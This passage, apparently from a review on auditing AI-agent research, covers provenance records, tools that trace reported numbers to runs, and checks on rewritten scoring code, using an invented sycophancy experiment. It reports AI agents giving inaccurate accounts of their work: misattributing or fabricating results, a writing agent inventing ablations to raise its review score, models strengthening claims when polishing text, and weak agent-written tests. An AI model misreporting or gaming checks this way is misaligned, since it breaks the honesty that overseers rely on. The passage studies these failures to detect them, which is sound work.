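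Yin and colleagues propose all of this but do not report a system that uses it. They suggest testing whether independent auditors can recover the evidence for each claim better with these records than with the best existing ones, and whether reviewers spot unsupported claims faster. They regard how much detail to record as the hardest open question. A log with an entry for every scratch file would be unmanageable, but leaving files out means deciding which ones matter before knowing where the errors are.

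### Three ways to capture the record

PROV-AGENT captures provenance while the system runs, by adding recording code to the tools. This preserves prompts and responses that might otherwise be lost. But a developer must prepare each tool in advance, and research agents often write new programs and run them from a command line. Recording the command doesn't show which files the program opened.

K-Dense BYOK, an open-source research assistant made by the company K-Dense, deals with this by comparing the working folder before and after each command. It labels a link between a step and a file "observed" if the comparison showed the change, "inferred" if a neighbouring step could have been responsible, and "declared" if the only evidence is the model's own report. But the application doesn't compute hashes for files above 512 megabytes, and stores only their size and time stamp, with a note to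 that effect. A model with two billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up about four gigabytes, so the log would contain no hash of the trained model, the most important file in the sycophancy experiment.

Records of running systems are usually kept in a database separate from the files they describe, so copying a file may leave its history behind. *TRACEs* (Anderson, Lofstead and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by putting the history inside each file. The workflow stores its data in containers. As soon as a step finishes, a small program on the same computer writes a record into the output container, listing an identifier, the inputs, the command, the software and the time.

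The researchers tested TRACEs on a seven-stage analysis that looks for genetic variants in the bacterium *E. coli*. They ran it on two, four and eight computers with two container formats, and every output file in all six set-ups had a complete record. The number of variants the analysis found in each of eight samples ranged from 4 to 790. Without rerunning anything, the researchers established from the embedded records that all eight runs used the same reference genome, software and commands, so only the input data differed. The records could not show whether the extra variants were real mutations or effects of how the laboratory had sequenced the samples.

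Embedding has a serious weakness for an experiment like the invented one, because when the agents delete the output of a failed run, they also delete its history. TRACEs also doesn't record decisions by AI models, and it relies on a predefined workflow. Anderson and colleagues have not yet measured how much time and storage the recording takes.

The remaining option is to rebuild the graph afterwards, which requires only that the logs were kept. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) first links two tool calls when the later one mentions a file name or web address that the earlier one returned. It treats weaker similarities, such as a shared table column, as candidate links. A language model may then propose changes to the graph, but the system rejects any that break the order of events or refer to things that don't exist. Exact links, candidate links and the model's edits remain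 distinguishable, so a reader can tell which parts are guesswork.

Even an exact filename match can mislead, because an agent may overwrite a file such as "score.py" with a different program. A log that mentions only the name can't always show which version a later step used. Wu and colleagues have hand-labelled 234 links in ten logs to test their method. They call the early results promising, but they are still running the full evaluation.

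Information that nobody recorded cannot be reconstructed later. *Beyond FAIR Data* (2026) describes an attempt to reconstruct past work at microscopy facilities using only the instruments' records. The facilities usually still had the data files, time stamps and settings, but detailed sample histories often remained with the visiting scientists. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) cite work that also could not fully recover the reasons for decisions from instrument traces.

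These methods lose different information, so a team can benefit from combining them. For the sycophancy experiment, the team could record each tool call and model request as it happens, store a hash and a short history with every file, and keep the raw logs for questions nobody anticipated.

### Hard cases

A team can keep a complete record of a bad experiment. If a programming mistake swapped the training labels and taught the model to give in to objections, the record would correctly link the faulty program to the resulting model, and a reader who opened the program could find the swap. A record helps less when the design is at fault. The published sycophancy benchmark SycEval did not separate the timing of an objection from whether the objection named an answer, and a perfect list of its inputs and steps would not have revealed the problem. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that a record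 can accurately describe a biased benchmark. At most, the record lets a critic examine the benchmark.

The record should include an agent's explanation of why it acted, but identify it as the agent's own writing. When Souza and colleagues query their graph for the reasoning behind a decision, they retrieve the model's response, which may not describe what actually led to the choice. Brueckner and colleagues cite research showing that such explanations are unreliable, so they keep two records. The agent writes its hypotheses, observations and decisions in a notebook, and the application separately logs what the agent did.

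The notebook is still useful because an explanation written before the result is harder to tailor to it than one written afterwards. Keeping both records can also expose a mismatch. If the agent regenerates a figure after describing it in the notebook, the file's hash changes and the application marks the citation as stale.

A log that the agent can overwrite is much weaker evidence, even if the agent does not intend to deceive anyone. The agents in the invented experiment deleted most of their failed runs, and a careless clean-up command could also remove the log. Brueckner and colleagues gave their agent no tool for writing to the provenance log, but the agent can run commands, and the log is a plain text file in the project folder. Unless something else blocks access, the agent could still alter or delete the log by accident. Storing the log under an account that the agent cannot use would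 be safer, and digital signatures or linked hashes can make later changes detectable.

An append-only log preserves an agent's entry, such as "I scored all 200 questions", whether or not it is correct. An entry is stronger evidence if the system that ran the scoring script created it.

### Records of agents in use

Recording provenance is established practice for conventional workflows, but the tools for agents are mostly prototypes, and none of the tests described here involved alignment research. Brueckner and colleagues compared K-Dense BYOK, which is in public beta, with two commercial research platforms on 20 scientific prompts. K-Dense BYOK supplied a record of the software environment every time, while Anthropic's platform, Claude Science, never did, although both were running Claude Opus 4.8. Whether a reader receives such a record therefore depends heavily on the software around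 the model.

The company ran and scored this comparison itself. The agent wrote the environment records, because the application's own log does not yet capture the software environment. Claude Science keeps environment information inside its own application, so the comparison measured what each platform provided. It did not test whether an independently written log helps people find errors.

Luthra and colleagues provide the best evidence from sustained work. At Brookhaven's National Synchrotron Light Source II, a US X-ray facility, a team of agents built on Claude Code operated the instrument, analysed the data and chose where to measure next, guided by one scientist. The work took more than 50 active hours over three sessions. The system kept every message between the agents and the scientist, as well as the old and new text of file edits made with the agents' editing tools.

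An automated audit then searched the messages for ideas, decisions, findings and corrections, and linked them to the edits that followed. About half of the decisions drew on input from another participant, and 59% to 68% of the error corrections involved more than one participant. Recording only which agent made the final edit would have missed much of this history.

The audit's links are judgements by a model. The system accepted a link when at least two of three verifiers agreed, but all three were Claude Opus 5.5 with differently worded instructions, so they could make the same mistakes. Luthra and colleagues therefore had people label samples of the messages and events, and had two OpenAI models label some of the chains that run from a decision or correction to its outcome. They treat these labels as independent readings of the transcripts rather than as correct answers.

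## Tracing each reported number to its run

The 78% in the invented sycophancy experiment could pass a weak check and fail a stricter one. The weakest check is whether the number is possible. With 200 questions, 78% is possible (156 correct answers) and 78.3% is not. A stricter check is whether the number appears anywhere in the agents' files. The strictest is whether the run with the method, model and questions named in the sentence scored 78%. A claim is traceable to its run only if it passes this last check.

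Alfaqeeh and colleagues show why the strictest check is necessary. They worked from the public files of the *Into the Unknown* benchmark.

### Where the unsupported numbers came from

The team first went back to the integrity verdicts of the benchmark's AI judge, which had failed 469 of 2,376 criteria. The failure rate was 52% for criteria that compare the paper with its code, 38% for criteria that check whether numbers match recorded outputs, and only 1% for criteria that check for results typed directly into the code.

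The typical failure was a slightly inaccurate description. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, and another claimed ten seeds when the agent had run nine. The judge seldom recorded selective reporting (5%), though omissions are harder to spot.

These verdicts don't show where a wrong number came from, so the researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. They set aside 45 as settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, they traced 158 to the right result and found 53 unsupported. Forty-seven of the 53 were in the agent's files, but under another run, metric or condition. The other six were not in the files. The researchers did not call any of these six fabricated, because some came from earlier literature and the agent may have calculated others while writing without saving them.

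The misattributed numbers fall into a few recurring patterns:

| Pattern | What the paper reports | Where the value occurs in the files |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | The standard deviation (0.0453) of a different run |
| Wrong model | A score of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The score of the baseline |
| Wrong aggregation | An average over three seeds | The result for a single seed |
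| Wrong condition | An error of 0.144 for a control | The error (0.1437) of a different version of the method |
| Unrelated line | A cost multiplier of 1.57 | A timer reading of 1.57 seconds |
| Setting, not result | A result of 0.1000 | A value in a training configuration |

A match in the files doesn't prove that the agent took the number from there. The files hold so many values that when the researchers slightly altered reported numbers, about 88% of the altered numbers also matched something. An invented number would therefore usually match something too, and the annotators would have labelled it misattributed. Only a few matches were to plainly unrelated lines such as timers, so most of the 47 are probably real values in the wrong place. Still, the split of 47 misattributed to 6 absent is less certain than it looks.

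### How the checker works

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then built a program that tries to trace each number automatically. It uses no AI model, so it gives the same answer every time, and a reader can see how it reached that answer.

The program first extracts claims from the paper's source text. It takes numbers with a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent, and skips other whole numbers, which are mostly counts and years. It also skips numbers with only one significant digit, because they would produce too many matches. It stores each number with the surrounding 160 characters or, if the number is in a table, with the row label, column heading and caption.

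It then lists the values in the agent's result files, such as logs and data tables, along with each value's label. The agent's code, notes and draft don't count as evidence, because the agent can type a number there that no experiment produced.

A stored value matches a claim if it rounds to the reported number at the reported precision. For percentages, the program also checks the stored value multiplied by 100, so a stored 0.0804 matches a reported 8.04%. The program ignores matches inside long lists of raw data, which rarely contain a summary result.

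Each remaining match gets a score for how well its label fits the sentence:

score = |C ∩ E| ÷ (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

Here C is the set of content words around the number in the paper, and E is the set of words that label the stored value, including its file name. |C ∩ E| counts the words they share, and |C ∪ E| counts the different words in both sets combined. If C has nine words, E has four and they share three, then |C ∪ E| is 10 and the score is 3 ÷ (√10 × √9), or about 0.32. Dividing by √|C ∪ E| lowers the scores of long, generic labels that share a few words with many passages. The program keeps the best score if it is at least 0.12.

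A good score can still be a coincidence, so the program repeats the search with up to ten decoys. A decoy has the same context as the claim but a slightly different value. For 0.8749, the decoys are 0.8747, 0.8751 and so on, in steps of two in the last digit, out to 0.8739 and 0.8759. The program then computes

p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of decoys)

and requires p to be no more than 0.1. With ten decoys, a claim that beats them all has p = 1/11, or about 0.09. One tie raises p to 2/11, or about 0.18, and the claim fails. The program certifies a claim that passes both tests.

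For example, one of the agents' papers reports that the half-chain entropy, a physical quantity, rises to 0.8749 bits. Two stored values match this number. The better match is 0.87487, which is labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits" and scores 0.38. No decoy scores as high, so the program certifies the claim. The human annotators also judged it traceable.

Another paper reports that an encoder (a component that converts sensor readings into a form the model can use) obtains 0.1000. This value matches 24 entries, so a plain search would accept it. The best match is a configuration setting that scores 0.11, just below the 0.12 threshold, so the program does not certify the claim. The annotators agreed that the value did not come from the result described. The researchers had fixed the threshold before they labelled any numbers, so they could not have chosen it to suit this case.

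### What the checker gets right and what it misses

Searching for the value alone rarely catches misattribution. It accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers, depending on the sample. The checker certified 85 of the 211 labelled numbers, and 78 of those 85 were traceable (92%, with a plausible range of 84% to 97%).

The tradeoff is that the checker would certify only about 23% of all the numbers in papers like these. The sample has a higher share of certified numbers because the team deliberately included many of them to measure how reliable certification is.

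Most of the protection against misattribution comes from the context score. Adding it to a plain search raised the share of accepted numbers that were traceable from 77% to 92%. The decoy test did not improve results further on the human labels, and it rejected some traceable numbers. On deliberately wrong values, however, it cut false certifications from 18.9% to 1.3%. It would therefore matter most if an agent invented a number that happened to resemble a stored one.

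The researchers also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same labelling guide and evidence as the annotators. The AI verifier found far more of the traceable numbers than the checker did, but it also let through more of the unsupported ones:

| Method | Traceable numbers accepted (of 158) | Unsupported numbers accepted (of 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the value | 100% | 94% |
| Checker | 49% | 13% |
| AI verifier | 95% | 36% |

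The AI verifier accepted 19 unsupported numbers. All were misattributed, which is the kind of error the checker was designed to catch.

The checker and the AI verifier work best together. On 129 numbers that the team had not used for tuning, both accepted 52, and 51 of those were traceable. When the checker did not certify a number but the AI verifier labeled it traceable, the AI verifier was right 80% of the time. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest letting the checker certify what it can and using the AI verifier to sort the rest for human review. The AI verifier could not replace the checker, because it was given only the three best matches from the checker's search.

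Most numbers that the checker does not certify are still traceable. Annotators traced 19 of the 31 uncertified numbers in the held-out sample and 61 of 95 in the earlier sample. The researchers examined 37 of these traceable numbers that the checker had missed. In 13 cases, the right entry scored just below the threshold, typically because the sentence reported several numbers and the extra words reduced its overlap with the entry. In 18, another entry, often a line in a log, scored higher than the right one. In the other six, neighbouring values had equally good labels.

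The invented experiment would probably run into the last of these problems. Its agents made 150 similar runs, and the decoys for 78% include 72%, 74% and 76%. If other runs with the same labels had those scores, three decoys would tie with the real value and p would be 4/11, or about 0.36, so the checker would not certify the 78% even if it were correct. Using a unique name for each method in both the result file and the sentence would break the tie.

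Certification rates also differ greatly between agents. On average, the checker certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6-Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6-Sol's, but only 8% to 17% in those of the other seven agents. It could process only four of GPT-6-Astra's papers and seven of GPT-5.6-Sol's. Claude-Opus-5.5 passed 90% of the AI judge's integrity questions, yet the checker certified only 14% of its numbers. The judge applied only two or three criteria per paper to tracing numbers, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that it may have checked the headline figures and missed the rest, but they have not tested this.

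### Numbers that the code inserts

Much of this tracing would be unnecessary if agents recorded the source of each number as they wrote. Telling them to be honest is not enough. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), an AI reviewer asked for more ablation studies (experiments that remove one component of a method at a time). The writing agent often invented them, and its review score went up. Explicitly banning invented results did not reliably stop this unless the agent also had enough real results to draw on.

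Stricter writing rules help somewhat. *Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) told models to link every claim to supplied evidence or leave a visible placeholder. The share of fabricated numbers fell from 21% to 5% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13% to 4% for GPT-5.2. This was a preliminary test on small, made-up datasets with models that are now old. When asked to polish an approved paragraph, the models still strengthened its claims in about 60% of revisions, compared with 100% without the rules.

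Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that agents insert values from result files instead of retyping them. They expect this to prevent most of the misattribution they saw, but did not test it. Some research teams already work this way. For *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026), agents wrote the experiment and analysis scripts, a script produced every reported number from logged files, and an automatic check compared the numbers with those files. The paper does not measure how many errors this prevented.

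*Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system that can make every number in a paper a link. A reader can click from the number to its formula, then to a table, an output file and the lines of code that produced it. The system wrote ten papers on two public datasets without a set research goal. The tables were correct in all ten, but two papers contained major errors. In one, the conclusions went beyond the analysis, and in the other the analysis was wrong, so a reader could have traced every number correctly and still been misled.

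The best evidence on this practice comes from *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026). For each number, the agent writes a recipe, a few lines of code that calculate the unrounded value from the raw data. Whenever the agent edits the paper, a program can rerun the recipe and check that the result rounds to the printed number. The recipe must not contain the printed number, and the data files it reads must not have changed since the session began.

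Nguyen and Bagci planted 138 errors in 24 draft papers and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 revise each draft in response to a review. What mattered was whether the check ran without the agent having to ask for it:

| Set-up | Planted errors left per paper |
|---|---|
| No check | 3.08 |
| Check available if the agent chooses to run it | 2.96 |
| Edits refused at random, with no check | 2.71 |
| Automatic check that reports errors | 0 |
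| Automatic check that blocks the edit | 0 |
| Program inserts the number from its recipe | 0 |

The automatic check worked just as well when a note from the "lead author" told the agent not to weaken the paper's headline results. An optional check was less predictable. With it, Claude Opus 5.5 left no planted errors, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 left about one in seven.

These planted errors were a favourable case, because every altered number already had a correct recipe. Nguyen and Bagci therefore also examined 300 numbers that agents had added or changed during revision. People recalculated 122 of them and found 16 errors. Rerunning recipes caught 14 of these errors but raised 27 false alarms. Searching for stored values caught three.

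In both errors that the recipes missed, the recipe correctly calculated something slightly different from what the sentence described. In one, the recipe counted 14 data series, but the sentence meant 12 distinct ones. A recipe that read the wrong run's score would also pass, so recipes don't rule out misattribution. They do make it easier to spot, because each one has a one-line description that a reader can compare with the sentence.

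The rule also led agents to add fewer numbers when the reviewer asked for more analysis. Agents that had to write recipes added 10 to 13 numbers per paper, compared with about 31 for agents without the rule.

### Claims bound to stored values

A simpler approach is to attach an identifier to each number. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) describes a system in which a database supplies values with identifiers, and the model must put the identifier next to any value it quotes. The software that displays the text looks up the stored value and marks the number as verified if the two agree under a stated rule, such as rounding to one decimal place. Every other number counts as unverified. The model can't mark its own numbers as verified, because the display software adds the mark.

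Solatorio proves that a number can receive the mark only if it agrees with a stored value, but does not measure how well the system works in practice. The proof does not cover the meaning of the sentence, so if an agent attached the identifier of the wrong run and copied that run's score correctly, the number would still get the mark. The system also can't yet verify calculated values. It could confirm the 70% and the 78% in the invented experiment, but not the eight-point gain between them.

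### Claims as executable tests

*From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) turns whole claims, not just single numbers, into tests that a computer can run. For each claim, its software, ARATest, needs a declaration of the quantities to compare, the cases the claim covers, the relation that should hold and the allowance for rounding. ARATest then reads the stored results and reports whether they satisfy the claim, violate it or cannot settle it. If it finds a violation, it also saves the values that show it, so anyone can repeat the check.

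Listing the cases a claim covers prevents unfair tests. One published paper claims that a new measure predicts a model's accuracy better than the usual one on four named datasets. The paper's table also contains a fifth dataset, on which the new measure does worse (0.582 against 0.980), but the claim explicitly excludes it. A test that covered the whole table would wrongly reject the claim.

He and colleagues tried this on 243 claims from 33 research projects. For 54 of them, they could write a faithful test and connect it to evidence. The software reached a verdict on 40 of those 54, finding that 32 held and eight did not. Four of the eight failures came from mistakes in converting the papers into machine-readable form, such as swapped column headings.

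Two others were errors in published papers, and the papers' authors confirmed both. One paper said that a method trained 8.4 times faster than a rival, but the times in its own table (5,128.3 and 592.1) give a ratio of 8.66. The 8.4 matched a table in an earlier version of the paper. The other paper reported average gains that matched those of a different method in the same paper. Both errors look like misattribution. Searching the current table for 8.4 would have found nothing, and a reader has to divide the two times to see the error.

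ARATest also found all 553 faults that the team had planted in result tables. An AI judge with the same evidence found 342, and one with a calculator found 319. None of the three raised a false alarm on the 19 correct cases. The gap is partly due to strict marking, because in 127 of its 211 misses, the judge without a calculator correctly rejected the claim but pointed to a different faulty comparison. The faults came from only two papers. ARATest also started with finished declarations, so the test does not measure how well an agent can write them.

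Writing the declaration is the hard part. He et al. designed their set of test types using the same 243 claims, so the 54 may overstate how many claims they could test in new papers. AI reviewers, not people, judged whether each declaration matched its claim. The researchers intend agents to write declarations during the research, but in this study all of them were added after the work was finished.

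## Checking that rewritten code still measures the same thing

A reader can trace a number to the right run and still be misled if the scoring code changed partway through the project. In the invented sycophancy experiment, an agent rewrote the scoring script between the 70% and 78% measurements. Suppose training had no effect and the model gave the same 200 replies before and after. In 140 it stuck to the correct answer, in 40 it gave in to the user, and in 20 it rambled without choosing an answer the script could read. The old script counts the 20 unreadable replies as wrong, which gives 140/200 = 70%. The rewritten script drops them, which gives 140/180 = 77.8%, rounded to 78%.

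The apparent gain of 16 questions is then no gain at all. Rounding helps hide this, because a score of 77.8% is impossible with 200 questions and would have made it clear that the denominator had changed.

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) found a far larger effect of the same kind when they audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*. On one task, the open model Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were correct. The benchmark's rule dropped the other 998, so the model scored 100.0%. Counting them as wrong gives 0.2%.

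Researchers use both rules. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) excludes unreadable replies, which hardly matters there because 99.9% were readable. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) counts them as wrong, on the grounds that answering in the requested format is partly a test of following instructions. The choice can greatly affect the scores of small models. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), one model with 1.7 billion parameters gave unreadable answers to 98.7% of a set of easy science questions, while many larger models gave almost none.

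Dropping unreadable replies is especially risky in a sycophancy test, because training might teach the model to ramble instead of conceding. If 20 of the 40 concessions turned into rambling, the new script would give a score of 140/160 = 87.5%, even though the model told the truth no more often than before.

### Refactoring, bug fixes and changes of method

Refactoring means rewriting code to improve its structure without changing its behaviour. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) defines behaviour by what a user of the program can observe. The new version must still compile, and the operations that both versions share must have the same visible effects, including any errors. For a scoring script, these effects are the verdict on each reply and the final score.

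A bug fix makes the code do what it was already supposed to do, while a change of method alters what it is supposed to do. If the old script couldn't parse replies like "I'd go with (A)", a fix would let it parse some of them. Leaving unparseable replies out of the count is a change of method, even if the agent only meant to tidy the script.

These labels are useful because each one makes a prediction that a supervisor can check:

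| Kind of change | What should happen to the verdicts | Earlier scores |
|---|---|---|
| Refactoring | Every reply keeps its verdict. | Still valid |
| Bug fix | Only the replies that the bug affected change. | Need correcting |
| Change of method | Any verdict may change. | Not comparable with new scores until the team rescores them |

### Why passing tests is weak evidence

Programmers usually check a refactoring with unit tests, which run a small piece of code on a chosen input and compare the output with a known right answer. This works well for a function that sorts a list, but nobody knows in advance what a newly trained model should score, so there is no right answer to compare with the 78%. Training is also partly random, so a score may change by chance.

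A wrong score also looks just like a right one. *Aligning Autoresearch* includes a set of training bugs that never raise an error, such as a pass through the training data that finishes without processing any of it. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, describe a similar bug in their own system for comparing research agents. Two parts of the system, written in different programming languages, used different defaults for the same value, so the system recorded every failed script as a success. Unit tests, integration tests and inspection of the output all missed the bug, and the team found it only by carefully going through the database.

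Repeating the experiment doesn't help if the fault is in the measuring code. In *MuninAI* (2026), a recording tool captured only a fraction of the passages a model had read, so an AI judge checked the model's claims against too little text. As a result, the experiment falsely showed almost no difference between two set-ups, and it did so with two models and in three runs.

Searching for high scores makes these errors more dangerous, because a bug that raises a method's score also makes that method more likely to be selected. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) warn in *AIRA2* that without a trustworthy score, even a perfect search would select methods that exploit flaws in the evaluation.

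Tests that agents write are also often weak. Banik (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, examined 86,156 changes to test files by five coding agents and found that 80.2% contained weak explicit checks or none. A test without checks fails only if the code crashes. In an example from *SWE Atlas* (2026), the tests GPT-5.4 had written for an email-handling function still passed after the benchmark replaced the function's whole body with an instruction to return zero.

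Agents also tend to rely on mocks, which are stand-ins that return prepared answers, according to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026). A mock model that always replies "(A)" would never produce the rambling reply that the two scoring scripts grade differently.

### Rescoring stored replies

The strongest check on a rewritten scoring script is to run the old and new versions on the same stored replies. No model has to run, so there is normally no randomness, and a correctly refactored script must give every reply the same verdict. In the example, the comparison would look like this:

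| Old script | New script | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 140 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 40 |
| Wrong | Dropped | 20 |

A supervisor who reads a few of the 20 replies in the last row will soon see what happened.

Comparing only the totals can hide changes that cancel out. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) scored 2,250 tutoring conversations with both a strict text-matching rule and an AI judge. The judge passed 949 conversations that the strict rule failed, and failed 67 that the strict rule passed. If 67 verdicts had changed in each direction, the success rate would have stayed the same even though 134 verdicts were different.

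This comparison is possible only if the team kept the raw replies, each with an identifier for its question. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) kept the result for each question but did not link the results across conditions, so it could not make the comparison.

Even a complete set of stored replies may lack the case that exposes a fault. If the model had always given a readable answer, the two scripts would have agreed on everything. The team should therefore add some awkward replies, such as an empty one, a refusal, and one that names two answers. Differential fuzzing automates this by generating many inputs and running both versions of a program on each. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that finding no difference still doesn't prove the versions are equivalent, because the inputs are only a sample.

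Rescoring also can't detect changes in how the model produces its replies. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran one model on 1,319 mathematics questions with different limits on answer length. The model scored 93.18% with a limit of 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text) and 0.08% with a limit of eight, because the lower limit cut off every answer. Both versions of a scoring script would mark the cut-off answers wrong. After a change to the prompts, generation settings or training code, the team has to run the model again.

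### Rerunning with the same seed

On graphics processors (GPUs), the same training code may give different results when run twice with the same seed. A correct rewrite may therefore fail the obvious check, which is to run the old and new versions with the same seed and see whether the results match exactly.

The underlying cause is that computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total becomes 1.01. In a language model, a difference this small can change which of two almost equally likely words is chosen, and the rest of the reply may then differ too.

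When a model runs on a shared server, the server processes requests in batches. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and a different batch size can change the order of the additions. Willison (2025) quotes this explanation from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which also shows that a GPU can repeat the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times with identical results, even though people often blame the GPU's many parallel calculations for the changes in order.

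*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measures the effect across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), accuracy in that study varied by up to nine percentage points on AIME'24, a mathematics test, even though the model always picked its most probable next token. Nine points is only about three of the test's 30 questions, but it is more than the eight-point gain in the invented experiment.

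Engineers can remove much of this variation with routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, though these reduce the speed of matrix multiplication by roughly 20%. Such routines may still give different results on another type of GPU. *OPEN-1B* (2026) therefore distinguishes determinism, where one machine always produces the same result, from reproducibility, where different machines produce results that are identical to the last bit. Determinism is enough for checking a refactoring if both versions run on the same machine with the same batch size and software.

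The team should first run the old code twice with the same random seed. If the two runs match exactly, the refactored code should normally match them too. A harmless rewrite can still change the results if it uses random numbers in a different order, for example by shuffling the data before setting the model's starting weights instead of afterwards. In that case, the programmer can restore the old order for the test.

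If repeated runs of the old code give different results, the team needs a tolerance, and the variation between those runs is the best guide to how large it should be. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat the training of a published model with 150 million parameters. The new run differed from the published one by more than the preset tolerance of 1%. The researchers then ran their own code again with the same seed, and their two runs differed by about as much, so the 1% limit had been too strict. However, if a team widens the tolerance to allow for such noise, the check will miss errors of the same size.

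### Relations that a correct scorer must satisfy

A metamorphic test changes the input in a known way and checks whether the output changes as expected, so it doesn't require knowing the correct output. *Rules to Tools* (2026) applies a similar idea to scientific programs written by agents, using known numerical relations as checks.

Shuffling the questions or entering every question and reply twice should not change the sycophancy score, and both versions of the script pass these tests. Replacing a wrong answer with gibberish should never raise the score, but the new script fails this test. It leaves one more reply out of the denominator, so the score rises from 140/180 (77.8%) to 140/179 (78.2%).

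Another useful test is to give the scorer a perfect set of answers, which should get the best possible score. *AgentDiscover* (2026) describes a benchmark for removing noise from a signal in which the true signal scored only 0.727, while a useless output containing two data points scored 0.9259.

Because metamorphic tests don't rely on the old code, they can find mistakes that the old and new versions share. But they catch only errors that break a relation someone thought to test, so they are a weaker check on a refactoring than an exact comparison of the old and new outputs.

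### Testing whether a difference is small enough

When training is random and exact matches are impossible, a team can still check whether the old and new code give results close enough for its purpose. An ordinary significance test can't show this, since a non-significant difference may only mean that the team did too few runs.

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the versions differ by at least some margin δ, and asks whether the data rule this out. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) sets out the usual procedure, called two one-sided tests. At the 5% level, the versions pass if the whole 90% confidence interval for their difference lies between −δ and +δ:

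−δ < D − t × SE and D + t × SE < δ

Here D is the difference between the two average scores, SE is the standard error of that difference, and t is a multiplier that shrinks as the number of runs grows.

Suppose the team chooses a margin of three points and trains five models with each version of the code. The old code's models average 74.0% and the new code's average 74.5%, with a standard deviation of two points in each group. Then D is 0.5, SE is √(2²/5 + 2²/5) ≈ 1.26, and t is 1.86. The interval runs from about −1.9 to 2.9, which is within the margin, so the versions pass. With three models per version, SE would be 1.63 and t would be 2.13, giving an interval of D ± 3.5. The versions would then fail even if their averages were identical.

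If the change affects only how one fixed model generates its replies, the team can compare the results question by question. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) shows why this takes fewer questions. If the versions disagree on a share *d* of the questions, the standard deviation of the per-question difference is √*d*. If the team treats the results as two separate samples, it is √(2*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the accuracy. With 70% accuracy and disagreement on 10% of the questions, these come to 0.32 and 0.65, so pairing cuts the number of questions needed by about three quarters. Even with pairing, 200 questions would give an interval of about ±3.7 points, which is too wide for a three-point margin, so the team would need more than 300.

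Whether a comparison passes depends heavily on the margin. In *MisconceptDialogue*, three of 15 comparisons between conditions passed with a margin of five points, and all 15 passed with a margin of ten. The team should choose the margin before seeing the results and make it well below the effect it hopes to measure, since a ten-point margin would be useless for checking an eight-point gain.

An equivalence test is the weakest of these checks because it is designed to allow small errors. A script that misgraded two replies in 200 could easily pass, whereas rescoring the stored replies would reveal both errors.

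### Which earlier results a change invalidates

A change to the code can make earlier results out of date, and the provenance graph shows which ones. Starting from the changed file, the team follows the links forward to everything that depended on it. How much work it has to repeat depends on where the change occurred:

| What changed | What the team can keep | What it must redo |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring script | Trained models and stored replies | Scores |
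| Test prompts or generation settings | Trained models | Replies and scores |
| Training code or training data | The original model and its score | Trained models, replies and scores |

In the invented experiment, the team needs to recalculate the 70% and every other score from the old script before comparing them with the 78%. With stored replies this should take minutes, whereas retraining all 150 models at half an hour each would take 75 hours on one chip. But the agents deleted most of the failed runs, so the team may have nothing left to rescore.

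Rescoring corrects the numbers, but it can't show what the agents would have tried if they had seen the new scores from the start. They used the early scores to decide what to try next, and may have abandoned a method that would have come out ahead under the new rule. A graph that includes these decisions can show which ones relied on old scores.

The team also needs to know which version of the scoring code produced each score. Gilda and Gilda revised the format of their evaluation results 13 times in five weeks, usually because a later analysis needed information they hadn't recorded. They recommend numbering the versions from the first day, because otherwise analysis scripts can compare incompatible scores without an error.

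Changes to scoring code should also be separate from changes to the method under test. If a single update alters both the training and the scoring, an eight-point gain could come from either. If the team changes the scoring first, it can rescore the untrained model before changing anything else. In the example, the untrained model would already score 78%, so the team would see that training had added nothing. Separate updates also let a reviewer approve one exact version of the scoring script.

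Evidence from ordinary software development gives some support for keeping refactoring separate from other work. *Refactoring Runaway* (2026) found that when coding agents mixed refactoring into bug fixes, their patches were less likely to compile and no more likely to solve the problem. Agents mixed the two less often than human developers did.

### How often agents' rewrites go wrong

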